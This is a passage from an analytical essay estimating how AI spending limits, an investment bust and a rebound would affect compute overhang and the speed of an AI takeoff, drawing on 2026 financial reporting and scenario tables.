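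Even now, a 4.4-fold increase in spending would add only as much effective compute as about seven months of growth at the recent pace, and most of it would arrive after a delay. Dean and Patel estimate that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so companies that want to spend $2 trillion in 2030 have to plan for it in 2028. A takeoff lasting less than two years would be nearly over before much of the new capacity opened. It would have to run on chips that companies had already installed or ordered, and on whatever its developers could rent from other users. Room to increase spending therefore has the most effect on takeoffs that last several years.

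The case for a faster takeoff rests on the last column. Between 2028 and 2033 the stock of chips grows tenfold, and algorithms improve sixfold if they slow along with compute, or 243-fold if they keep tripling each year. In 2033, a system that needed a new idea could run on ten times as many chips as in 2028. Dean and Patel point out that chips lose their value within about three years, but this changes the result little because chips bought in the previous three years make up 1.7 billion of the 2.4 billion in 2033.

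*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses this second argument to favor reaching AGI early, before the overhang grows. A commenter on the post estimated that if better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, pausing AI research for six months now would take away three months later, because hardware would keep improving during the pause. A leveling off of spending would take away less time, because developers would keep training the largest models they could afford and selling the results, so chips would not pile up unused.

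Chips installed after the limit are an overhang only to the extent that developers are not already using them to run their best methods. If human-level AI comes from steadily larger and better versions of current systems, each improvement goes into use as it arrives, so the 2.4 billion chips are already running something almost as good, and takeoff is slower than it would be today. If human-level AI comes from an idea that nobody has found by then, those chips could allow a sudden improvement. But if the leading laboratories had already absorbed most of the world's supply, the discoverer would have less room to take chips from other users.

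The limit could also rise. Dean and Patel sketched a scenario in which AI investment grows smoothly and then accelerates because AI is automating work, and the economy is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035. AI spending could then grow by 30 percent a year without taking a larger share of output, compared with 5 percent in an ordinary economy. By 2036, in their scenario, AI would use twice as much electricity as the United States now generates. AI that falls short of human level could raise the limit in this way if companies outside the AI industry put it to work quickly enough.

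## Whether an investment bust would rebuild the overhang

If AI spending levels off, developers keep training the largest models they can afford. A crash could do more damage to the slow-takeoff prediction. If AI revenue disappointed and lenders withdrew, builders would cancel chip orders, rents on installed chips would fall, and researchers would continue with smaller budgets. If someone demonstrated a system in high demand a few years later, money would return at once to a field with cheap chips and several years of better methods. That would be the late jump that Christiano expected early investment to prevent.

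### How much the chips have to earn

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the five largest buyers have about $1.67 trillion of equipment by the end of 2027. To cover a 25 percent annual loss of value and a 15 percent return to investors, that equipment has to earn about $670 billion a year in gross profit, which is what customers pay minus running costs such as electricity. With an 8 percent return and a 15 percent loss of value, the requirement falls to about $500 billion.

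Chip rents give the gentler assumptions some support. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports October data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which every chip tracked rented for 9 to 143 percent more than if its value had fallen evenly over six years. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in that result.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of $131 billion is a fifth of the higher requirement and a quarter of the lower one. Only part of that revenue goes to the owners of the chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its almost $17 billion in revenue on compute and infrastructure.

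The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because some of the equipment runs search, shopping and ordinary cloud services, which earn money without AI, and Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI products. But about $420 billion of the $670 billion just covers the equipment's yearly loss of value, and that is already about three times the run rate of the two companies in the comparison. The other $250 billion is the return to investors. If AI sellers kept a third of what their customers gained, customers would have to gain about $2 trillion a year to cover the full amount, or 6 percent of US output. In a 2004 paper, Nordhaus estimated that past innovators had kept only about 2.2 percent, less than the figure Harford cites. At that share, customers would have to gain about $30 trillion a year, nearly as much as the whole of US output.

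Builders that borrow at high rates need to earn more from their equipment. On 25 November the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18 percent, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). A company that borrows at that rate needs 43 cents a year from each dollar of equipment. A company that borrows at 5.75 percent, the rate on most of the protected debt for Anthropic's Google chips, needs 31 cents. Weak builders can therefore fail while stronger ones make money from the same chips.

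### The case that a bust is coming

In *Russell's Teapot*, a working paper published in April 2026, Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued that the boom was in its final stage. He saw four warning signs: cash shortages at AI companies, a price war with cheaper Chinese models, trouble in private credit, and slow growth combined with high inflation. But he thinks the boom would fail even without them, because AI will raise productivity too little to repay the spending. In his account, each gain also creates work, since people have to supervise the systems, correct their errors and maintain the poor code they write.

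Some of the later news fits his account. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, also describes the autumn stall in OpenAI's revenue, citing unnamed sources. Friar confirmed in an interview that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, so the earlier reports of $70 billion were probably wrong. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

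Lenders have become warier. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default reached record highs in November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Chips may also be getting easier to find. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

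These problems can reinforce each other. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) describes a circle in which falling share prices make it harder to raise money, companies postpone data centers, and chipmakers lose orders and cut their own investment. Guarantees between companies add to the risk. Minevich's *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026) notes that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, one of its customers. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia might lose the sales and owe the rent.

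### The case against a bust

The best reply to Storm, who thought AI companies would probably never make a profit on their models, is what has happened since April. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first half of 2026. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over those six months, according to *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) on Global Rift, a little-known site that relays the figure from Fortune. Some of Storm's evidence on productivity is also dated, including the METR trial of early-2025 tools. The four-country survey that Wells described is stronger evidence for his view, because it covers much more than the AI companies.

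Supporters of the boom say that, unlike the telecom carriers of the 1990s, companies are using what they build. The analyst Nicholas Mersch made this argument in March. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) still found strong demand in December, and listed borrowing costs and power as the main constraints. In the Andreessen Horowitz data, rents for Nvidia's H100 rose 35 percent from January to October, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. But those figures predate the glut that The Information described.

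OpenAI's stall may be specific to the company. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a poorly received model, GPT-6.2, and Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cautions that slower growth at one large customer does not necessarily mean fewer chip orders across the industry.

The damage also fell unevenly at first. Baker (2026) wrote in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* that in early November the worst losses were at neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, while the largest cloud companies were little affected. But CNA reported that by 25 November Alphabet's shares were about 35 percent below their midyear level. Share prices are a poor guide to spending, however. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price within a week of listing and were 45 percent above it by early December.

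So far, weaker builders are struggling to raise money, but the largest companies have not cut their plans. Contracts will slow any fall in spending. Anthropic, for example, can't cancel roughly 80 percent of the $518 billion of computing commitments in its draft prospectus. Global Rift expects the real test in 2027 and 2028, when debts and computing contracts come due together, and Minevich expects a wave of distressed projects between 2028 and 2031.

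### Spending halves for three years, then returns

Suppose spending on the largest training runs falls to half its peak, stays there for three years and returns to the peak in the fourth. Algorithms still become three times as efficient each year, and FLOP per dollar rises by 30 percent a year. After three years, a developer can match the best model trained at the peak with 1/27 of the compute. Since chips are also cheaper, the cost falls to 1/59 of the original, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $17 million.

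Developers would have been using the better methods all along, so the overhang would be smaller than it sounds. In the third year they would spend half as much as at the peak, but each dollar would be 59 times as effective, giving them 30 times the peak's effective compute. When spending doubles in the fourth year, effective compute would grow 7.8-fold, compared with almost 12-fold a year at the recent pace of the boom.

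The next table varies the depth of the slump. In every row, spending in the fourth year equals the old peak.

| Spending on the largest run during the slump | Effective compute in year 3 (peak = 1) | Growth in year 4 | Growth in year 4 if algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the peak (no slump) | 59 | 3.9-fold | 2-fold |
| Falls to half and stays there | 30 | 7.8-fold | 3.9-fold |
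| Halves every year, to an eighth | 7.4 | 31-fold | 16-fold |
| Stops completely | 1, the old model | 231-fold | 14-fold |

Better methods create an overhang only when nobody can afford to use them at scale. The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on how far the budget for the largest training run falls.

A fall to half seems much more plausible than a fall to an eighth. Anthropic's customers already pay more than enough to cover its compute for training, research and internal use, so it could keep training large models even if investors stopped funding it, as long as they stayed. OpenAI loses much more money and would have to cut more deeply. An industry-wide fall to an eighth would probably require customers to leave too.

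A rebound after a bust would fall far short of Christiano's condition for moving toward Yudkowsky's view, which is a single year of spending ten times as large as all earlier spending combined. The four largest companies will have spent about $1.7 trillion on capex from 2022 to 2026, and three years at half the 2026 rate would add $1.1 trillion. If spending then returned to the 2026 rate of $730 billion, that year's spending would be about a quarter of the $2.8 trillion already spent.

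A rebound from an eighth of the earlier spending is harder for him to dismiss. In his sequence of training runs, each costs twice as much as the one six months earlier, so spending quadruples in a year. An eightfold rebound in a year would be three doublings instead of two. That is abrupt, but far smaller than a thousandfold jump in a field that nobody had funded.

### What could change the size of the jump

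Methods might improve more slowly in a slump, because researchers with less compute have to test their ideas on smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that algorithms improve only about 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3.4 instead of 27. The jump in the last row of the table would shrink from 231-fold to 14-fold.

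Pay cuts could have the opposite effect. Dcahn argues that incentives at large laboratories favor projects that produce results within one to three years, and that office politics favor fashionable ideas over radical ones. If a slump sent some researchers back to universities, language models might improve more slowly, but an unexpected new method might become more likely.

The stock of chips would keep growing even in a slump. Suppose the global stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 30 million added that year. If spending on chips then halved and stayed there, buyers would still add about 78 million by the end of 2029, because each dollar buys more compute every year. Even if every chip from before the slump had worn out by then, more capacity would remain than exists today. A slump would not make the hardware overhang larger than continued spending would, but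 it could leave more of the chips idle or running older models.

Some of that hardware may not be usable. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, mentions AI hardware sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity. A developer can't run a new system on those chips until they have power, and in a slump fewer companies would pay to connect them.

Cheap chips would also attract other users. Much of the fiber laid in the 1990s went unused because few homes had fast connections, but any company with an internet connection can rent an AI chip. As rents fell, customers could run longer tasks or use AI for work that had been too expensive. A developer with a better system would then have to outbid them, as it would today.

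The rebound might take more than a year. Chip suppliers could become as cautious about expanding as turbine makers did after their own bust. If investment returned suddenly, it would at first mostly raise the rent on chips already installed.

### Who could buy the idle chips

Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032, according to Minevich, so some idle chips already have a buyer. Among the largest cloud companies, Microsoft is best placed to take up others, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more than their operations brought in last quarter. OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and Anthropic has about as much. But both have promised most of that money and more to suppliers under long contracts, many at fixed prices that would look high after a crash. A rich company or government without such contracts could rent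 at the lower price, as YouTube and Netflix benefited from fiber that others had paid to lay.

A small team could afford more than it can now. In mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). DeepSeek got about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP from each hour of chip time. At that rate and the October transaction price, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.2 billion. Methods 27 times as efficient would cut that to $43 million, and halving rents as well would cut it to about $21 million.

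A startup could raise that much, but it would only get a model as good as the best of 2025. Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on training, research and internal use, and even half of that is almost 300 times the startup's bill. The startup would be following the leaders at low cost, as DeepSeek did.

To overtake the laboratories, a small team would need a method they lacked, and cheaper chips would help only if the cost of trying that method fell within a certain range. On Byrnes's estimate, a brain-like system would cost about $13,000 to train, so a small team could afford the chips even without a crash. If Greenblatt is right that the first working version would fill a large data center, most small teams could not afford it even at half the rent. Cheap chips could decide the outcome for a method that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to try, but after a crash few investors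 would want to lend a small AI team that much.
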